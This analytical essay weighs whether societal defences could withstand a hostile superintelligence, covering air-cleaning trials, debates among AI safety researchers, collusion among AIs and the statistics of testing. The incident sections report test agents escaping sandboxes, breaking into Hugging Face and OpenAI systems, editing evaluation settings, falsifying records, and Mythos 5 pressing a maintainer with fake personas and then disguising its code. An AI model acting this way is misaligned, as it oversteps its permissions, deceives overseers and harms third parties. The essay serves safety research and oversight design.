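Randomised trials have been much less encouraging. In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025) installed lamps that kill airborne germs in four Australian care homes and switched them on and off in six-week periods for two years. There were 248 infections with the lamps off and 227 with them on. The infection rate was 9% lower with the lamps on, but this could be chance, as the margin of error ran from a 23% fall to a 9% rise. An analysis of the long-term trend, which was not in the original plan, found a clearer fall of 12%, still far short of the 75% fall that a fourfold cut would require.

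The lamps were only in shared spaces, so they could not stop infections in bedrooms. But in *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, researchers put portable filters in bedrooms as well and found no evidence of fewer infections. *Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools*, a trial covering 200 classrooms, found no overall reduction in the amount of virus where purifiers were running. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 Danish care homes, two of which had a newer kind of lamp. The researchers did not choose those two at random, so the trial could at most show whether a randomised one was worth running.

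How much this matters depends on the disease. The table keeps Buterin's figures for early warning and immunity and changes only the effect of cleaner air. An R₀ of 15 is typical of measles, and 3 is close to the R₀ of the first strain of Covid.

| Cut from cleaner air | Total cut | R if R₀ = 15 | R if R₀ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (Buterin's figure) | 18 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3.8 (Italian classrooms) | 17 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
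| 1.1 (UV lamps in Australian care homes) | 5 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| None | 4.5 | 3.3 | 0.7 |

With the care-home result, the three measures would still stop a disease like early Covid. They would not stop one like measles, but they would slow it down. Growing from one case to a million takes about five rounds of infection at R = 15 and between twelve and thirteen at R = 3. At two weeks a round, that is about 10 weeks at R = 15 and 25 at R = 3, and the extra time could be enough to begin giving people a vaccine or treatment.

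The trials tested today's devices in parts of buildings, but Buterin is writing about a world with much better ones nearly everywhere. He also wants sensors that continuously read the genetic sequences of viruses in the environment. These sensors could detect new sequences, while the common PCR test can find only those its designers already know. The attack in *AI 2027* depends on a disease that spreads silently, so an early alarm might defeat it even if the filters were mediocre.

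### Avoiding total defeat

Buterin argues that a high probability of even partial failure could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, though he doesn't claim that people would win a war against it cleanly. Suppose an AI expects to get 80% of what it wants by continuing to behave well, everything if an attack succeeds and nothing if it fails. It should attack only if the chance of success is above 80%. Defences that cut this chance from 99% to 70% would therefore deter it, even though they would still fail 70% of the time if it attacked.

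An AI with little to lose is harder to deter. Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, point out that an AI which expects its makers to shut it down may prefer a poor chance of victory to certain defeat. If it expects to get only 5% of what it wants by waiting, any chance of victory above 5% justifies an attack. But such an AI would probably attack early, before it had gathered the resources of Consensus-1.

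Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, answered Buterin in detail in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He concedes that a real conflict would probably be messier than the scenario's, but he separates preventing a sudden knockout from winning the war. Even if France had a power grid that a superintelligence couldn't hack, it would still have to beat an army of robots and drones from American and Chinese factories. This limits what Buterin's argument can establish, because people who survived an attack but had no clear path back to control would still have lost control under the stricter official definition.

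Buterin does consider attacks that combine disease with other means. He names three conditions under which his defences could protect more than a small community of enthusiasts:

- Local authorities run physical security, and Consensus-1 doesn't control all of them.
- Consensus-1 can't hack every country's or city's defences and disable them at once.
- Consensus-1 doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

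He thinks local control is uncertain, since governments might all depend on one contractor or might choose locally developed and open-source systems. He is more optimistic than most about the other two conditions because he hopes for secure software and loyal AI advisers.

These conditions protect people only if all three hold, unlike layers of defence, any one of which may be enough. If each condition has an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance that they all do is 51%. They could also fail together. A government that bought its policing, network security and news summaries from one AI supplier would lose all three services if that supplier's AI turned hostile.

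Otto and SammyDMartin generalise this into a "single domain theorem", under which the whole defence fails if attackers can win in one domain that is sufficient for takeover. As worded, this is true by definition, but it is useful because it makes defenders ask which domains are sufficient. Otto and SammyDMartin judge that biology strongly favours attackers at present and that computer networks moderately do, though they call these estimates speculative. If Buterin is right, hardening society could mean that winning in biology is no longer sufficient for takeover. His disease measures don't cover insect-sized killer drones or "mirror life" (organisms made of mirror-image molecules), but he doubts that either could bring a sudden, clean victory.

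### When the attacker builds the defences

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, objects that Buterin has overlooked who would invent this equipment. In *AI 2027*, the best AI systems belong to one hostile coalition, and nearly all new technology comes from them. Demski argues that if a filter or vaccine would block a takeover, those systems could fail to develop it or could deliver a version that worked badly. Even very different defences could then fail for the same reason, because they would have the same designer.

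Kokotajlo makes the same objection, and expects no trustworthy rival to be available because he imagines the leading AI companies merging with their competitors, or driving them out of business, during 2028. Buterin suggests that by 2030 people could wear devices that detect an infection and print a treatment on the spot. Kokotajlo agrees that this would be plausible if a trustworthy superintelligence were competing with the hostile ones. Otherwise, he argues, only the hostile AIs could develop the devices, and would sabotage them. He also fears that a trustworthy AI six months behind the leader would lose, since the leader might find a strategy its rival had missed or a way to undermine the rival's defences.

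Tom Davidson, who also studies AI takeovers, thinks a six-month delay would matter much less, because physical equipment takes years to build and install. If fitting the world's buildings with filters takes six years at a steady pace, a defender who starts six months late is never more than a twelfth of the buildings behind. The attacker's factories and robots take time to build too. This is a good reply to the idea that six months must be decisive, but it is weaker if the attacker can strike with what already exists, because slow construction then mainly delays the defenders.

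Davidson also doubts that an AI could withhold defensive ideas without being caught. He suggests that a company ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts came up with an excellent idea that the AI had left out, that would be some evidence of sabotage, and the company could train the AI not to do it again. If the experts had a 30% chance of thinking of any particular idea, an AI that withheld five ideas would have an 83% chance of being caught on at least one. The chance would fall to 30% if the AI withheld only the most important idea.

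Kokotajlo answers that people would disagree about what an omission meant. He says that if outside experts listed ways for OpenAI to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, OpenAI would probably not be doing any of their top ten. Yet few people treat this as proof of bad intentions, because reasonable people disagree about priorities. A hostile AI could likewise run many impressive defensive projects and neglect the few that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, replies that a company's whole staff has far more power over its AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepts this for a company whose staff all distrust the AI and want better defences, but he had been imagining one whose leaders trust it while a few junior employees worry. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how much the people in charge would distrust the AI.

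Comparing lists also can't reveal that the AI has done a listed project badly. Some defences are easier to check for this than others. Anyone with a particle counter can check whether an air filter works, and a small proof checker can test a proof that no human understands. A rare, delayed fault in a vaccine would be much harder to find. Defenders who don't trust their AI should prefer defences that people can test with simple tools, even if they are less advanced.

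Yudkowsky's objection is about people's habits. He asks why, if defensive AI tends to stay ahead of destructive AI, nobody built an AI in advance to talk people out of delusions that chatbots have encouraged. He adds that even after Covid, governments did not stop laboratory work that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in preventing the next disaster. People do sometimes act in time. Companies and governments spent years fixing date errors in software before 1 January 2000, though they had a deadline that nobody could dispute. Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start on software flaws, but repairs fell far behind discoveries. Yudkowsky's examples are a strong reason not to assume that people will use a defence just because it exists, though they don't show that preparation is impossible.

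### Whether defenders need the attacker's abilities

Demski's objection would matter less if people could defend themselves with weaker AI. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* tentatively proposes that they can't, because a defensive AI needs broadly all the abilities of the AIs it defends against, though perhaps at a different level. An attacker and a defender both have to understand the system they are fighting over and search it for weak points. Even a very unequal war includes fights in which both sides need the same skills, such as two groups of soldiers shooting at each other. If the thesis is true, people could be permanently safe from a dangerous AI only by building one that is just as dangerous and making sure it stays on their side.

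The thesis is false as a general rule, and the essay also gives the main reason, which is that a defender can block a whole class of attacks without knowing the individual attacks in it. A filter that catches particles of a certain size catches them whatever virus they carry, even one that nobody could have designed a year earlier. A longer RSA key makes factoring harder for every attacker who uses the known methods. Amateurs can defend against the ring attack that beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than they are.

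It is more plausible where the defender has to find each weakness before the attacker does, as with flaws in ordinary software, or where two armies fight directly. Knowing that a defence is complete also takes more expertise than using it. A caretaker can change an air filter, but establishing that no dangerous disease could get in another way requires much more knowledge of biology. An attacker with better science might know of a route that the defenders had never considered, as the cavalry of 1825 had never considered guided missiles. Strong AI may therefore be needed to invent some defences and look for gaps, while people and weaker AI systems do most of the installing, running and testing.

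A defensive AI as capable as the attacker would still have to act within the law, or its owners would become liable. Otto and SammyDMartin observe that a private security company's AI could do little outside its clients' systems, while a police AI would have to wait for a crime and stay within its own country. The attacker could steal money, break into computers and deceive people anywhere. But the defender would have open access to money, staff and government help. Which advantage is greater probably depends on how early the authorities recognise the attack.

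### Several developers and the risk of collusion

People are more likely to have a strong AI they can trust if several developers are close to the lead. Suppose each has a 20% chance of producing an AI that is both competitive and trustworthy. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* developers succeeds is 1 − 0.8^n. But Demski warns that even hundreds of companies would use similar methods and data. The last column of the table assumes a 50% chance that a shared flaw in these methods makes every AI untrustworthy. If there is no such flaw, each developer has a 40% chance of success, which keeps its overall chance at 20%.

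| Number of developers | At least one succeeds, if independent | At least one succeeds, with a possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 39% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% |

Going from one developer to three nearly doubles the chance even with the shared flaw, but going from five to ten adds little. More developers also make a hostile AI more likely to appear, and competition pushes each company to spend less on safety.

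AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) works through such a case. At the start of 2027, three American companies are within a month of one another in AI development. One of them produces a trustworthy AI, but the leading company's AI and its Chinese rival are hostile and cooperate with each other. The hostile pair gain influence over several countries' weapons but estimate their chance of a takeover at only 10%, so they threaten war and offer a deal. Under the deal, humanity keeps the Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe, and the hostile AIs get everything else. This resembles the deterrence Buterin hopes for, although it ends in a settlement under threat. The scenario's writer says he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues, and Kokotajlo finds the story a little too optimistic.

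If none of the strong AIs is trustworthy, people have to hope that the AIs work against one another. Finnveden expects them to cooperate, overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson asks why they would all side with one another rather than make a deal with people. A single defector could expose the plot, and people can offer contracts that courts will enforce, while an AI planning to break every law would struggle to convince the others that it will keep its promises. If each of five plotters had an independent 10% chance of informing on the others, there would be a 41% chance that at least one did.

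Finnveden supports offering such deals but doubts they would be reliable. He thinks an ambitious AI might demand a large share of all future resources, which people are unlikely to offer. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, argues that people couldn't enforce any bargain with a superintelligence once it no longer needed them. People also have to believe an informer. In AI Futures Project's scenario, the trustworthy AI and the hostile one examine and accuse each other, and the experts can't tell with confidence which is right. The honest AI still has an advantage, because a liar has to keep its story consistent with all the evidence, but people may not have enough time for that advantage to take effect.

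Having several developers also helps little if one pulls far ahead. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Buterin explained that whether this happens depends on the pattern of growth. If every AI's power doubles every three months, a six-month lead makes the leader four times as powerful as its rival, and that ratio stays constant. If growth keeps speeding up, the ratio rises. This would happen, for example, if an AI's power were proportional to 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of months left before it reaches some explosive point, and a rival were six months behind.

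| Months left for the leader | Months left for the rival | Leader's power compared with the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30 | 1.25 times |
| 6 | 12 | 2 times |
| 1 | 7 | 7 times |

Buterin thinks the worst case is a sudden breakthrough that its discoverer can immediately use to find all the others. Kokotajlo's six months could therefore matter little or prove fatal. Limits on factories and electricity would stop power from growing indefinitely, which again supports Davidson's view.

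Buterin concludes from this that building one dominant AI and hoping it is benevolent may make people less safe, since nobody could resist if it turned out hostile. Kokotajlo agrees that one dominant AI is not the only way forward, and that hostility to open-source AI carries risks. But he wants governments to jointly control the development of the most powerful systems, because he expects attackers to have the advantage.

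### Preparing without knowing who will attack

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues for hardening without relying on any takeover scenario. Most AI safety policy tries to control which abilities AI systems have and who can use them. This gets harder as the technology becomes cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later one company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. Bernardi and colleagues therefore argue that society should also reduce the harm an ability does once it has spread. They call this adaptation.

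"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation into three parts. Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI harder or more costly to attempt, defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. Against an engineered disease, for example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can check their customers' orders, clean air can reduce infections, and hospitals with spare beds can save more of those who fall ill. None of these measures requires anyone to know beforehand which AI or person will attack. Clean air and spare beds also help against natural epidemics, so people have a reason to pay for them even if they think a hostile AI is unlikely.

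Buterin has a similar preference, which he describes as armouring the sheep instead of hunting the wolves. He worries that a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it for its own attack. Kokotajlo replies that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't practical. He thinks it may be acceptable for weaker AIs to be hostile, but never for the strongest. The two approaches can support each other, because imperfect defences have less to withstand when there are fewer dangerous AIs.

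Adaptive defences work only as fast as people adopt them. Suppose a measles-like disease has an R₀ of 15, and everyone already has Buterin's early warnings and better immunity, which bring R down to 3.3. If half of transmission happens in places where the air is made four times cleaner, R falls only to 2.1. Clean air would have to cover more than 93% of transmission to bring R below one. Wealthy cities that cleaned the air in every office and school would still depend on clean air in homes, on buses and in poorer countries.

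Preparations in 2025 and 2026 have been uneven. The care-home trials are some progress, because they show which equipment needs improvement before anyone spends heavily on it. In May 2025 the member states of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement, but left the rules for sharing virus samples and vaccines to later talks. That August the US government began closing 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million, although these vaccines are among the quickest to adapt to a new virus. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises that the research institute RAND ran with 119 officials and experts, who had to respond to a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. The exercises exposed gaps in what the participants' institutions could do, even though the virus in the scenario had been released by accident.

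## What incidents and tests can show

In July 2026, AI agents taking cybersecurity tests attacked real computers and people outside the tests. They were trying to pass, not to take over the world, and they worked against their restrictions because the restrictions made passing harder. That makes them adversarial models, though far weaker than a superintelligence. Their developers and outside investigators have published unusually detailed accounts of which defences held.

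### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no direct connection to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company also had controls on outgoing network traffic and a security tool that watched for suspicious activity. It had switched off the filters that block cyberattacks by its public models, because they would have hidden what the models could do. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and AI reviewer that restrain its models in commercial use.

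The weak point was a server that supplied software packages to the sandboxes. Agents used it to leave one another messages, and previously unknown flaws in it let them reach the internet. This was a common-cause failure, because the separation between agents and their separation from the outside world both failed through the same server.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, the security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the server, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, blocked the flaws they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet about 47 hours after the rebuilt server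 came online. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task, but they believed that a scorer would read their records and fail any that cheated. OpenAI had apparently installed no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully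 without attacking anyone.

Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that helped the others. Of 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. This supports Finnveden's expectation that AI systems would cooperate against people. But about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The incident is therefore weaker evidence about whether rival companies' systems would help one another.

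On 11 July the agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from one foothold to administrator access to several groups of linked computers. They downloaded four private code repositories and read some internal data. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, with the help of an AI system that sorts its security alerts, and had cut the agents off by 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models or published software.

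Hugging Face recognised within days that its attacker was an autonomous AI. This supports Kraus, who finds it implausible that intelligence agencies in the story of Sable keep blaming human hackers for the AI's attacks. But Hugging Face did not know whose AI it was. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, nine days after the first command, while investigating alarms about something else.

When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, filters meant to stop attackers blocked its requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The company switched to an open model on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident.

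### The attack on OpenAI's own computers

The alarms OpenAI was investigating concerned its own research computers. On 19 July, agents in a sandbox used a publicly known flaw in the operating system to take control of the machine they were running on, then moved into connected systems. In a separate test the same day, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator access. They then took control of a group of linked computers and obtained credentials for other internal services. In *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes a later OpenAI account, which adds that five agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

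The sandbox and the network controls had failed again, and the tests still ran without the filters that OpenAI uses in its products. This time, the security tool flagged unusual access requests on the day of the attack. Early on 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI found no effect on customers' data or its products, though the agents had opened connections that might have exposed part of its internal systems to the internet.

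The first group of agents left material that gave the second group a head start, even though the two were different AI models. In the model of repeated attempts, by contrast, an attacker that fails unnoticed is back where it started.

The owner of the models behind the Hugging Face attack also needed more than a week to find them all, even though the models were not trying to hide from a shutdown. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was off, but they later found another version running and shut it down on 29 July.

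### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had given the models internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. The remaining defences were a sandbox that separated the models from AISI's other systems, and general security monitoring not designed to watch these tests.

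AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

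The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI's monitoring noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alarm. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, so some of it went unnoticed for up to three days. AISI found no resulting harm, though it warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people's vigilance. No agent escaped the sandbox, but none tried to, so the incident provides little evidence of how strong it was.

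AISI and Anthropic both published further studies in October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. AISI (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

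Newer models behaved better in the replays, but the two organisations disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the competing explanations as improved training and awareness of being tested. If training explains the improvement, it should carry over to ordinary use, but if the models behaved well because they recognised a test, the replays are little evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

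### What the record leaves out

An attack that succeeds and stays hidden never enters the record. If defenders notice nine attacks in ten, ten known attacks suggest about 11 in total, but if they notice only one in ten, the total is about 100. The detection rate can't be worked out from known incidents alone, because they include only the attacks that somebody noticed. The agents in July were also easy to notice, because they overloaded one server and left tens of thousands of messages on another.

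AISI is searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed. Two independent searches would give a rough estimate of how many incidents remain undiscovered. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 20 incidents in old records and another finds 15, with ten in common. The second team found half of the first team's incidents, so it probably found about half of all incidents, which makes the total about 30. Together the teams found 25, leaving about five that both missed. But an incident that is hard for one team to find is probably hard for the other too, so the true total is likely to be higher, especially if an AI has hidden evidence of its actions.

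Agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to falsify their records. Wijk and colleagues found false command results in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. Those they found were small, obvious tests meant to fool an automatic scorer, but the investigators could not rule out subtler falsification. They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had carried out about 5% of the attack. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. A hostile AI could exploit this reliance on an AI investigator, because the two might share a reason to mislead people.

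OpenAI also limited the scope of the investigation, excluding the effectiveness of its safeguards and the attack on its own computers. The public account of which layers failed therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. Anthropic has agreed to a broader METR investigation of other incidents, in which it told Claude that it was in an offline simulation when a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of those incidents and question employees about confidential matters.

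The missing safeguards, by contrast, make defences look weaker in the record than they usually are. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could cut its models' tendency to break into computing infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents that joined the attack, only about seven would have joined, and they would have had far fewer discoveries to share. But developers keep testing and using powerful models without these safeguards, and an adaptive attacker would choose to act when they are missing.

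The tests also encouraged cheating. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In some runs, AISI's instructions wrongly suggested that no legitimate solution existed. Agents given solvable tasks might have misbehaved much less, although some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

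Published incident reports also omit the number of runs in which nothing happened. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants developers to log them systematically. If developers also logged ordinary runs, researchers could calculate incident rates and see whether they were rising.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose defenders test a system 300 times and nobody breaches it. If each test has a chance *p* of a breach, and the tests are independent, the chance that *n* tests all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

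p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes 300 tests without a breach, the defenders can say with 95% confidence that its breach rate is below about 1%, because a system with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Statisticians call this the rule of three, since the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests.

| Independent tests without a breach | Upper limit on the breach rate (95% confidence) |
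|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

Small tests therefore prove very little. Mythos 5 went outside the limits in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models stayed within the limits in all 44 of their combined runs. If AISI divided those runs evenly, each model had about nine, and nine runs without a violation are compatible with any violation rate up to about 28%. The results therefore do not show that the five were safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

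Even a 1% limit on an attacker's success rate may not be reassuring. An attacker that succeeds in 1% of attempts, and that defenders catch after only 1% of its failures, has about an even chance of succeeding before it is caught.

The calculation also requires independent tests. If the 300 tests are 30 minor variations on each of ten attacks, and all variations of an attack succeed or fail together, the defenders have in effect run ten tests and the limit is 26%. AISI's runs were not fully independent either, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

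Most importantly, the limit applies only to attackers like those in the tests. KataGo learned to stop the original ring attack, but a retrained version of the attack still beat it. A 1% limit measured against this year's models would not directly apply to next year's, or to a person who had spent months studying the system.

### Whether weak AI systems can stand in for strong ones

Yudkowsky and Soares think that tests on present models will never settle the matter. They argue that an AI that people can test without risking their lives is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. They compare relying on such tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth. They are arguing against the hope that each generation of AI can help make the next one safe, but the argument applies equally to defences.

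Kraus replies that they do not clearly explain why they expect such a clean break between the AI systems people can safely study and the first ones that could win. He suggests that they may be assuming a sudden leap in ability, like the one from chimpanzees to humans. He argues that without such a leap, testing and improving AI systems one generation at a time could continue to work.

But even a steady trend can be hard to see in tests. Suppose the breach rate against some defence rises tenfold with each generation of AI, and developers run 300 independent tests on each generation.

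| Generation | True breach rate | Chance that all 300 tests pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 97% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 74% |
| 4 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 10% | practically none |

There is a 72% chance that the first three generations would all pass, in which case the developers would see no trend. The fourth would probably produce a few breaches, which would be a useful warning if the developers stopped there. If they skipped from the third generation to the fifth, their last clean result would come from an attacker whose breach rate was a hundredth of the new one's. Kraus's step-by-step approach therefore depends on the steps being small as well as on there being no leap. Developers could see the trend earlier by testing with some layers removed, so that breaches were common enough to count.

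An AI's behaviour could also change suddenly while its abilities grew steadily. For example, an AI might attack only if it expected at least an 85% chance of winning. If that chance started at 40% and rose by ten percentage points each generation, the first five generations would behave peacefully and the sixth would attack. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion about peaceful behaviour in tests therefore doesn't depend on a leap in ability.

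But testers can order a model to attack a copy of the defences and measure how far it gets, as AISI and OpenAI do in their cyber tests, so they need not wait for it to attack on its own initiative. This makes it easier to test whether an AI could win than whether it would try. A hostile model might deliberately do badly in such a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In July the agents instead went to extraordinary lengths for a better score, but a model that understood what the score was for might behave differently.

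Yudkowsky and Soares are right that no test on a weaker AI can prove that a defence would hold against a superintelligence. Such tests can still expose bad defences long before anyone can prove that a defence is sufficient, because one that fails against present models is very unlikely to do better against stronger ones.

### Whether the claim can be tested at all

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, argue that forecasts of AI doom like Yudkowsky and Soares's are unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could prove them wrong. If an AI attacks people, a pessimist can count that as confirmation. If it behaves well, the pessimist can say that it is too weak to win or is waiting for a better moment. If both results fit the forecast equally well, neither is evidence for it.

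Another reason the tailored reading of the claim about defences is hard to test is that a single attack can't prove or disprove it. If the attack succeeds, a different defence might have held, and if it fails, a different attack might have worked.

A forecast can be definite about the result while being vague about the method. Yudkowsky's prediction that Kasparov would win was like this, since a loss or a draw would have counted against it. But people can watch the result of a chess game and play again, whereas the decisive result of a conflict with a hostile AI might come only once, and too late to help anyone.

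An untestable forecast can still be true. The forecast that good defences would hold against a superintelligence is just as hard to check in advance as the forecast that they would fail, so the difficulty of testing is a reason for both sides to be less confident.

Both sides can do better by making narrower predictions with numbers. Amodei's forecast about a captured internet at least has a deadline. A pessimist might predict that a particular model will breach a particular defence in at least 5% of tests. If 300 independent tests then produced no breach, the prediction would almost certainly be wrong, because with a 5% breach rate the chance of that result is only about one in five million.

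The July attacks fit Yudkowsky and Soares's view that an AI trained to succeed will pursue success in ways its makers did not intend. But they are only modest evidence for their whole forecast, because many people who reject it expected the same thing. OpenAI points out that researchers have known for years that models find unintended ways to earn rewards. An observation should change someone's mind only to the extent that it is more likely under one view than the other. If a person gives a claim even odds, then sees evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is false, her estimate should fall to 25%.

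### Observations that should change people's minds

Breach rates would be most informative if developers measured them across a range of capability gaps. They could have their newest model attack defences that rely on AI tools one, two and three generations older. If each extra generation multiplied the odds of a breach by ten, a rate of 0.1% would rise to 1%, then 9%, then 50%, which would support the claim. A rate that levelled off at a few per cent, however wide the gap, would count against it. The results would probably differ between layers of defence. Encryption might hold at gaps where human judgement failed, and defenders would then know which to rely on.

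Testers could also measure how often the same attack gets past more than one layer. They often learn only which layer stopped an attack, but they could run every attack against each layer separately. Suppose that out of 1,000 attacks, each of two layers misses 100. If the layers fail independently, about 10 attacks (1%) should get past both. If 60 do, the rate is 6%. A low overlap would be encouraging for defenders, provided the attackers had been free to study both layers, and a high one would support the pessimists. OpenAI has since announced separate network controls around each sandbox and around the wider system. Testing them this way would show whether they are as independent as the company intends.

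Defenders also need to detect an attack faster than it does damage. In July the agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face took about two days to cut them off, and OpenAI took nine days to realise the agents were its own. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a serious problem. Together with its 30-minute rule for pausing, that makes about an hour, in which an attacker 13 times as fast as July's would do the same damage. It would be a bad sign for defenders if attacks sped up faster than responses, and a good sign if responses stayed well ahead through several generations of AI.

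Repair times also matter. The attack on OpenAI's own computers used a flaw that was already public, so a quicker repair would have blocked that route. The claim would be weaker if the time from finding a flaw to fixing it everywhere fell as quickly as the time attackers need to find one. Defenders should also record how long each repaired system lasts before someone breaches it again. OpenAI's rebuilt server lasted about two days. If later repairs lasted two weeks and then two months against equally determined attackers, flaws would seem to be running out. If a better model always needed only two days to breach the repaired system, repairs would be adding little protection.

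A long period without incidents would be harder to interpret. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If later models hide better, a lack of incidents could mean either that defences are working or that attacks are going undetected. Planting harmless fake attacks can help defenders tell which, much as airports test their screeners with fake images of weapons. If monitors catch 95% of the planted attacks, the chance that three real attacks of the same kind would all go unnoticed is about one in 8,000, compared with 51% if monitors catch only 20%.
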